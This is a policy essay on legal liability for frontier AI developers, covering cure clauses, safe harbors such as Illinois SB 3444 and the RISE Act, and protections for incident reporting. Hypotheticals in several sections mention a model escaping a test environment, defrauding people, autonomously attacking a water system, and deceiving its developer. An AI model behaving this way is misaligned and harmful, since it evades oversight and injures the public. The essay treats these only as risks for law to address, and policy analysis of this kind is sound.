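Fixes also need testing. The update that made ChatGPT too flattering had passed OpenAI's main tests, although some testers had felt that something was slightly off. A developer rushing to meet a legal deadline could introduce a new flaw, or install a filter so broad that it blocks answers doctors and security researchers need.

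These arguments are much stronger for documents than for dangerous models. Experience with the state privacy laws suggests that companies respond well to notices about their policies, but correcting a privacy policy undoes much more of the violation than correcting a safeguard does. Uncertainty about the standard is also a poor excuse for obvious failures, such as leaving model weights on an unprotected server.

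A cure clause can require immediate interim measures to protect users while the developer works on and tests a permanent fix. These could include restoring an older version, switching off the affected feature or limiting it to verified customers. In a hypothetical case, a jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day and a permanent fix takes 60 days. Without interim measures, the jailbreak would succeed 3,000 times after notice. If the developer introduced a restriction after two days that stopped 90 percent of these attempts, the total would fall to (2 × 50) + (58 × 5) = 390.

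In software security, more dangerous flaws already get shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. An AI law could likewise give a developer 60 days to complete a report but only a day or two to restrict a model that is helping people commit serious crimes.

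Interim measures can also disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on the feature the developer switches off, and a false alarm would interrupt their work needlessly. That risk is a reason to let the developer choose the least disruptive measure that works and challenge the order quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous feature running for 60 days.

Interim measures also do little to encourage care before the notice. A legislature might therefore still want to forgive only part of the penalty, or forgive it only if nobody was hurt and the developer had already tested for the problem.

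The measures that matter against stolen weights and mass-casualty events have to come before release. A frontier law could exclude these failures from its cure clause, along with any violation the developer committed knowingly. It could keep the full 60 days for late documents and honest errors in documents. The regulator would judge the remaining cases, mostly jailbreaks and other flaws in hosted models, where the right deadline depends on how much harm the model could do before the developer fixes it.

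## Would immunity in return for published safety documents reduce risk?

A safe harbor can reward a developer for taking precautions before release, when they can still prevent the worst accidents. Some American bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they publish documents about their models' safety, and other proposals would protect developers that pass a private inspection. How much a developer would have to do in return depends on the wording of each proposal.

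### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, concerns doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals who use AI in their work for clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Congress had not enacted it by its planned start date of 1 December 2025.

If a doctor relied on a model's wrong answer and injured a patient, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. To get this immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card describes the training data, tests, limits and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the hidden prompt that the model receives before a user's question and the guidance for people who rate its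 answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known limits and failures.

The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. The developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. It loses its immunity only if it misses that deadline and the missing update then causes harm.

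Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its medical model sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. It has until 31 March to add this failure to its documents. A patient who gets the wrong dose on 20 March would have no claim against the developer, unless waiting that long was reckless. Once the developer has updated the documents, it keeps its immunity even if it never fixes the model, unless leaving it unfixed is reckless. The rule works like a cure period for the documents. It also has a knowledge trigger, because a developer that never discovers the failure doesn't have to update anything.

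The RISE Act would do little about catastrophic misuse, since a terrorist isn't a licensed professional serving a client.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, deals with much larger harms. It would apply when a frontier model causes or "materially" enables the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

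The developer wouldn't be liable for such a disaster if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol must contain a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests its models, decides what is too risky, protects their weights and watches for harm after release. The transparency report summarizes the test results. The bill sets no minimum standard for these documents or the practices they describe. For example, a protocol must state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so a developer could comply by saying that they won't.

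The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. A developer that promised to monitor users for signs of weapons work but stopped a month after release could keep its immunity unless stopping was reckless.

Some developers could qualify with even less effort. A developer wouldn't need new documents for a model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in abilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's code of practice or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal agreement must allow testing, but the models don't have to pass. Complying with a similar framework in another state would also count. Lying about the federal agreement would violate the bill, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

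### Private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes stricter conditions for immunity. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit, and receive protection from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models.

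The protection wouldn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the developer could still face a lawsuit. SB 3444, by contrast, would protect a developer even if its model acted on its own, as long as the damage was large enough.

Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the threat is less believable if most of the industry uses the same certifier, because the commission would have to expose all those companies to lawsuits over one company's failure.

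California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. The original bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill didn't become law that year. In 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed a smaller measure, a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

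### The case for a shield

Supporters of these designs argue that companies need to know the rules in advance, which negligence law often doesn't allow. Ball points out that the first real standards for frontier AI could come from a judge and jury with no special knowledge of the subject, in whichever case reaches trial first. Most tort cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so developers could also wait years for any guidance.

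In the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy liability insurance. Ball attributes this to unpredictable verdicts.

Publication before release can also warn users earlier than a lawsuit would. A court can order a developer to hand over its records only once someone has sued, usually after someone has been hurt. Under the RISE Act, a hospital could read about a model's known failures before using it on its first patient. The bill also calls for more disclosure than the state frontier laws, which don't require developers to publish hidden prompts or instructions to raters.

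Offering immunity to developers that publish safety documents may survive legal challenges that a mandate to publish them wouldn't. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A developer that chooses to publish a document in return for immunity has a harder time claiming that the state forced it to speak.

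Ball's main argument concerns misuse. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for crimes its customers commit with electricity. An AI model can help with almost any task, including crimes, so its developer could have foreseen almost any misuse. Ball imagines a world of apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the owner had to pay for everything the drinkers later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

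Victims also tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese company's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American harmed by the agent would find Anthropic the easiest to sue, even if only the agent's maker had been careless. Liability could be especially harsh for developers that release their models' weights, because a victim could always argue that keeping the model on the developer's own servers would have been safer.

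Finally, lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. According to Ball, victims receive roughly half the money awarded in tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. In a federal program for people injured by vaccines, an estimated 85 percent goes to the victims.

The arguments about clarity and early publication seem strong, but the comparison with utilities is weaker. A phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script, whereas a developer trains the model that does, and that model can often refuse the request. Ball also acknowledges that many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Unlike the vaccine program, which pays injured people without making them prove negligence, the three proposals would take away a claim without replacing it.

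### A published plan may change little

Planning can reduce harm even when the law doesn't require particular measures. In the 1990s, some American states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce pollution. Bennear (2007) compared factories across the country and found that toxic releases fell more in states with these rules. But these states made planning mandatory and offered no immunity in return.

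Many large developers already publish safety frameworks, voluntarily or because California requires them to. SB 3444 would give these developers immunity for work they had already done or had to do anyway, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

Developers also write these documents themselves and can revise them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the decision. Such flexibility can be reasonable, but a developer that can rewrite its plan has some control over what it must do to stay immune.

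All three designs excuse ordinary negligence for the harms they cover. Suppose an engineer forgets to turn on a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and nobody checks for a month. That is probably negligent, but it may not be reckless, because recklessness usually requires knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Many accidents come from such oversights. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), law professor Anat Lior said that SB 3444 was "setting the bar very low" and noted that courts typically don't consider the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities.

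SB 3444 also removes liability where the harm is greatest. If a model autonomously attacked a water system and seriously injured 99 people, they could still bring ordinary claims against the developer, but if it seriously injured 100, the developer could be immune from all their claims. A legislature worried about ruinous verdicts could cap the total a developer owes without eliminating liability.

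The bill's protection would remove an effective deterrent for accidents a little above its threshold of $1 billion in property damage, because a large developer can pay that much. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, for example, cost $1.5 billion. Liability deters accidents costing trillions poorly anyway, because no company could pay for them in full.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

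OpenAI had wanted states to accept other governments' safety rules since at least August 2025, when its global affairs chief wrote to California's governor on the subject in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. SB 3444 contained clauses of this kind alongside its immunity, and its sponsor called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer.

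OpenAI endorsed the bill in April 2026. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework.

Anthropic opposed the bill that month. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic supported a competing bill that required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but did not shield them from liability. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

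OpenAI changed its position in May, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She wrote that the company had backed the bill because it moved states toward common standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for approval. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because immunity was the bill's central provision and OpenAI could have expected people to take its support for the bill, without any objection, as support for immunity.

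OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to the competing bill, which required outside audits. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Transformer raises the possibility that OpenAI had come to take the risks more seriously, or had simply noticed the change in public opinion. Either way, its reversal weakens the claim that developers need immunity before they will accept safety duties, because both companies endorsed yearly audits without getting it in return.

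### Proposals to increase liability

Other legislators want to make developers easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill, numbered S. 2937 (Stone, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, 2025), would create a federal product liability law for AI. Developers could face claims over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about what a system can do (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). In March 2026, a Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act proposed a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

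Two later proposals focus on AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so their liability would still depend on the care they took.

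Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill's aim as making it easier for third parties to sue, which would help people who never used the agent that harmed them.

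Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, with a safe harbor for developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems, who would face only ordinary liability. A developer would earn protection by building a less dangerous system, which is a much bigger change than publishing a document.

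If Congress passed a strict liability law, the conditions of a safe harbor would matter more because the protection would be worth far more to developers. A legislature that exempted developers from strict liability for publishing a model card would give up a strong incentive in return for a precaution that takes little effort.

The Trump administration opposes a liability shield but prefers existing law to new rules. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability." He said the companies were offering to slow down in return for a waiver, according to Bracken (2026), *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

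This doesn't quite match what the companies had asked for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay calling for slower development and "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between developers. The waiver would most likely be from antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from coordinating, and it wouldn't stop victims from suing. OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill but disavowed the shield four months before Bessent spoke.

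Denying developers immunity also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be liable. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under today's law.

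Congress may also decide which state rules stay in force. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers, and let the federal government block unsafe models. They had not yet published any text.

### Cybersecurity safe harbors

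Several states already protect companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. It gives a company an affirmative defense when customers sue over stolen data and claim that the company's security was careless. The company must prove that it had and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its program.

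This defense has stricter conditions than SB 3444, because an outside body writes the standard and the company has to keep following it. It's also narrower, since it covers tort claims but not, for example, a claim that the company broke a contract.

Utah passed a similar law in 2021. A company loses the defense if it knew about a specific threat, failed to act on it within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of it. The law makes a useful exception for risk assessments that a company does to improve its security, which don't count as notice of a threat. The company can therefore look for weaknesses with less fear of losing the defense by doing so.

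Other states offer less protection. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, so victims can still recover their losses. Texas did the same in 2025, but only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The smallest of these can qualify with simple steps such as password rules and staff training, while the larger ones must follow a fuller framework. In 2024 Florida's governor vetoed a broader bill because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

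There is no good evidence yet that these laws have reduced data breaches. Companies that adopt a framework may do so because customers, insurers or regulators demand it. The protection may also be worth little, since American courts have dismissed many data breach suits in which the victims couldn't show that anyone had misused their data. The laws do show that a legislature can tie protection to an outside standard and to continued compliance without making the law unworkable.

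### Medical guidelines

Medicine offers better evidence on what happens when following a standard protects someone from lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) examined 266 malpractice claims filed against doctors in Oregon between 2002 and 2009. They asked how the claims would have ended if Oregon had protected doctors who followed clinical guidelines, which are published recommendations for treating particular conditions. They concluded that the protection would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only about 1 percent of claims, or roughly three.

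Under negligence law, a doctor who follows a good guideline already has a strong defense, so an official safe harbor rarely changes who wins. Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might be to patients, if the promise of protection led more doctors to follow guidelines. They applied a hypothetical rule to old claims, so they couldn't observe whether it would have that effect.

Maine tried something similar in the 1990s. Doctors in four specialties could use state-approved guidelines as a defense, and patients couldn't use the same guidelines against them. Doctors seem to have almost never used the defense, and the program ended without clear effects on claims.

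Changes to the legal standard of care itself have influenced doctors more. For much of the 20th century, many American courts judged doctors by local custom, and states later switched to a national standard at different times. Frakes (2013) found that after a state switched, the gap between its use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30 to 50 percent.

Frakes and Jena (2016) found that the quality of care seemed to improve where the new rule held doctors to a higher standard. It didn't noticeably fall where the rule arguably accepted a lower one, or where states limited damages. This gives some support to the case for a shield, because it suggests that less liability doesn't always mean less care. But doctors have reasons besides liability to be careful, since they see the people they might hurt and can lose their licenses. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing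 a stranger's attack has fewer such reasons.

### Who writes the standard and who checks it

The RISE Act requires, among other things, that a developer's model card describe its model at least as rigorously as those of "industry peers." This would bring a careless developer up to the usual level, but if every developer published a thin model card, thin cards would meet this requirement.

American courts long ago rejected industry practice as the measure of reasonable care. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. The tugs had no working radios, and few tugs at the time carried them. The court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A safe harbor based on industry practice would prevent courts from reaching that conclusion.

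A government agency could set a higher standard but might update it slowly. Ohio instead relies on private or federal frameworks and sets a deadline for adopting revisions, which works because security experts revise those frameworks regularly. A one-year deadline would be too long for frontier AI because a developer may release several models in that time. Competing certifiers could move faster, and Ball expects them to use AI for some of the work, such as writing tests.

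Certifiers would still depend on income from the companies they certify. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a similar arrangement in an experiment in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who checked its pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

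Ball would address conflicts of interest by making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many of the staff came from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. These rules wouldn't change who pays the certifier. The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment and central payment would make certification more trustworthy, but random assignment would also remove the competition among certifiers for developers' business, which Ball wants.

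### A presumption or full immunity?

A legislature can offer developers weaker protection than immunity. Ball suggests that full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care above it. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, which leaves smaller harms to ordinary law and protects developers from liability for the largest. Ball would also consider using a presumption for all claims, but expects some developers would then decline to take part.

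Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling a $10 billion disaster. Monitoring users after release would cost $30 million and cut that chance to 1 percent. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have a 50 percent chance of winning if the developer hadn't monitored its users and a 10 percent chance if it had. A presumption of reasonable care would reduce those chances to 30 and 5 percent.

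| Rule | Expected damages without monitoring | Expected damages with monitoring | What monitoring saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $60 million | $5 million | $55 million |
| Full immunity for publishing documents | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full immunity only with monitoring | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

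Monitoring costs $30 million and prevents $100 million in expected harm. The developer would pay for it under every rule except immunity in return for publishing safety documents. The presumption in the developer's favor weakens the incentive, though. If monitoring cost $70 million, a developer with the presumption would skip it, while one under ordinary negligence law would still pay.

Immunity that depends on monitoring gives the developer the strongest incentive in this example. But it requires the legislature or a certifier to know that monitoring is the right precaution and to check that the developer keeps doing it. If they choose the wrong precaution, full immunity leaves the developer with no legal reason to take a better one. A presumption is safer when nobody is sure which precautions are right, because victims can still try to prove that the developer should have done more.

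Full immunity can also end a case before the developer has to hand over any internal records, whereas a presumption normally lets the case continue long enough for victims to request them. A published safety plan would help victims with those requests, because they could read what the developer had promised to do.

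## Would legal protection bring more AI incidents to light?

The state laws do not require developers to report most failures of frontier models, so the authorities will learn of these failures only if developers volunteer the information. The laws do little to protect developers that volunteer it.

### What developers have to report

The state laws count the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would drop that condition. If a thief copied a model's weights but didn't use them, the federal bill would require a report within 72 hours, while no state law would require one. The bill would also cover any "loss of control" of a model, a phrase it doesn't define.

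Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Proposed FRONTIER Act |
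|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | Same list, but weight theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York | 72 hours, as in New York |
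| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | The state's yearly public report must be anonymized | Only officials with a need to know have access |
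| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million (large developers only) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (large developers only) | Same as New York | $1 million for each day of the violation (all frontier developers) |

The biggest change in the federal bill is the daily penalty. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own incident-reporting duties against developers. It would not change generally applicable laws, so injured people could probably still sue under ordinary tort law.

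The incident reports required by the states are short. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require the same four items. A developer could provide all four accurately without explaining what it had done wrong.

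Large developers must also send the states a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes harm, but only if the developer has assessed it.

### Three kinds of protection

A legislature can protect a company that reports an incident in three ways, which people often confuse:

- Confidentiality restricts who can read the report.
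- A use limit restricts what the report can prove. Officials may read it, but nobody can use it as evidence against the company.
- Forgiveness reduces or cancels the penalty for the violation that the company reports.

A law can offer confidentiality, a use limit, or forgiveness without the other two. If a developer's report is confidential but has no use limit, a journalist can't get a copy, but a plaintiff may be able to obtain one in a lawsuit and show it to the jury. With a use limit alone, a newspaper could publish the report, but it couldn't be used in a trial. With forgiveness alone, the state waives its penalty, but victims can still quote the report when they sue for damages.

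California and New York keep incident reports confidential by exempting them from public records requests. The exemptions don't stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy, and American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. Neither law limits the use of a report against the developer that filed it. Morrison Foerster mentions no such limit in its summary of the Illinois law, and the federal bill has none for incident reports. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from federal public records requests, but not developers' incident reports.

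The reports can also reach officials with the power to sue. In Illinois, they go directly to the attorney general. In New York, the office that receives them must consider passing them to the attorney general, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Under the federal bill, a state attorney general who opts in could receive the reports and sue over violations of the reporting duty.

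Forgiving penalties would do little to encourage reporting under the state laws because an incident isn't itself a violation. A large developer faces a penalty if it hides the incident, lies about it, or has broken its own safety framework. Even then, forgiving a $1 million penalty would persuade few large developers to report.

Suppose a developer must report an incident but thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of being caught if it stays silent. Reporting would raise the victims' chance of winning a $200 million lawsuit by 5 percentage points, which would cost the developer an expected $10 million. Under California's law, the expected penalty for silence is $100,000 (10 percent of $1 million), so a developer that cares only about money would not report. Under the federal bill, the penalty could reach $200 million if the incident came out 200 days after the deadline. The expected penalty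 would then be up to $20 million, and the developer would report.

A use limit could achieve the same result by removing the $10 million cost of reporting, but unlike the higher penalty, it would come partly at the victims' expense.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

The best-known system of protected reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same place and survived. United had warned its own pilots about it, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

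The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes identifying details before sharing anything.

A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by sending NASA a report within 10 days, though the FAA can still record the violation. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime or an accident, and doesn't suggest that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no FAA violation in the past five years. Separately, a federal regulation prevents the FAA from using the reports in enforcement cases, except for information about accidents and crimes.

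The system therefore combines all three kinds of protection but withholds them in the most serious cases. It received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Air traffic has also increased, and filing a report online is much easier than mailing one, so the increase in reports doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous or that protection caused all the growth.

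Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament required air traffic controllers and pilots to report safety incidents, with penalties for failing to do so. Those who reported promptly were promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the Danish air traffic control service, wrote that the service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. An increase this large is hard to explain without the new law, but the law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

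People also seem to report more when they are more likely to be caught. Tamuz (1987) found that reports to NASA increased after the FAA installed software that automatically detected when aircraft flew too close together. A pilot who knew that a computer had probably recorded the mistake had more reason to obtain the waiver.

It's harder to show that the reports made flying safer. NASA uses them to warn of specific hazards, such as a confusing runway layout, and American airline travel has become much safer since the 1970s. But aircraft, training and navigation equipment have improved too, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports.

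The NASA system also protects individual pilots much more than airlines, which makes it an imperfect model for AI developers. The FAA has a separate program for airlines, but it can fail. In March 2007, for example, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes on almost 60,000 flights without a required inspection for cracks. It then flew them on another 1,451 flights before finishing the inspections, and six of the planes had cracks.

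An FAA supervisor had accepted Southwest's disclosure even though the planes were still flying. The airline eventually paid $7.5 million, but only after inspectors had complained to Congress. A safe harbor for reports needs to require companies to deal with the danger promptly, or they can use reports to keep operating despite it.

### Companies that report their own pollution

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties to companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offense. A company that finds a violation in some other way can have that part reduced by 75 percent. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

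To qualify, the company must normally report within 21 days of discovering the violation and fix it within 60 days. It must find the problem before the government or a plaintiff would have. Repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify. The policy thus combines self-report credit with a cure period, but only for companies that come forward first.

Companies mostly used the EPA's self-audit policy to disclose small problems. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were more likely to involve missing reports or records than pollution.

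There are at least two explanations. Companies may have hidden their worst violations because a reduced penalty, lawsuits and cleanup would still have been expensive. Or audits may find more paperwork errors than illegal emissions. Either way, a large number of disclosures was weak evidence that the policy was uncovering serious pollution.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) combined records of disclosures with records of inspections and other enforcement to study why some facilities disclosed violations and others didn't. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them and if their state offered immunity for violations they reported, so the threat of punishment and the promise of leniency seemed to work together.

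In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that after facilities disclosed violations, regulators inspected them less often, and the facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This is the best evidence here that self-reporting can accompany a reduction in harm. But companies chose whether to disclose, so the ones that did may already have been planning to improve.

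The prospect of fewer inspections can also lead companies to disclose trivial problems. In a study of facilities that handled hazardous waste, Stafford (2007) also found that disclosure led to fewer inspections. The reduction was larger for facilities with poor records, so a company with a serious problem could report a minor one to keep inspectors away. An AI regulator could avoid this by never treating a developer's reports as a reason to test its models less.

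### Cartels

Price-fixing cartels have much more reason to stay secret, because their members can go to prison. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically granted immunity from prosecution to the first company that confesses before an investigation begins. The immunity also covers employees who cooperate. A company may still qualify after an investigation starts, but the second company to come forward generally does not.

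The department had received about one leniency application a year under the previous, less predictable policy, but it soon received more than one a month under the new one.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated the effect using 342 cartels that the department discovered between 1985 and 2005. Miller looked at how the number of discoveries changed over time, because nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden, and a higher count could therefore mean either better detection or more cartels. If leniency helped the authorities find existing cartels, discoveries should rise sharply at first. If it also discouraged companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level.

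Cartel discoveries rose and then fell under the leniency policy. Miller fitted a model to the data and estimated that leniency increased the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by 62 percent and reduced the rate at which companies formed them by 59 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about undiscovered cartels, but the rise and fall in discoveries is hard to explain if leniency merely rewarded companies for reporting violations they would have reported anyway.

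Full forgiveness could deter cartels because each member had to worry that another would confess first. A frontier developer that hides a dangerous test result may have no partner in the violation, but its employees, auditors and customers can create a similar worry if they are free to speak. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

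Under the leniency program, a company that escapes prosecution still owes damages to the customers it overcharged. Since 2004, it has been able to avoid the usual triple damages and pay only for the harm from its own sales if it helps the victims with their lawsuit. The company's report and cooperation make it easier for victims to recover damages from the other cartel members.

### How a reporting safe harbor for AI could work

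*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers share safety information with governments, other developers and independent experts, giving each group what it needs. The paper considers protection from some liability as one way to encourage this.

Protection would probably help most with near misses, such as a model escaping from a test environment without hurting anyone. The developer and its competitors can learn from the event, and no victims need the report as evidence. The case for protection is weaker after an injury, because developers have more to hide and victims could lose more. The NASA system makes roughly this distinction by excluding accidents.

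The state laws require reports mainly after someone has suffered harm. California also encourages reports about non-frontier models, but offers only confidentiality in return. A legislature could require reports of near misses and limit their use in court, while still allowing courts to use reports of actual injuries.

The reports also need to reach people who can act on them. California's agency may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's may share them with other government bodies. Neither law sets up a way to warn other developers. The agencies' yearly public reports will contain only anonymized totals and other general information. California's first report is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

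The TWA pilots in 1974 needed a specific warning within six weeks, and a yearly total wouldn't have helped them. Developers may need a similarly quick and specific warning about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. An agency could remove the first developer's name and send the technical details to the others within days, though it would have to keep those details away from potential attackers.

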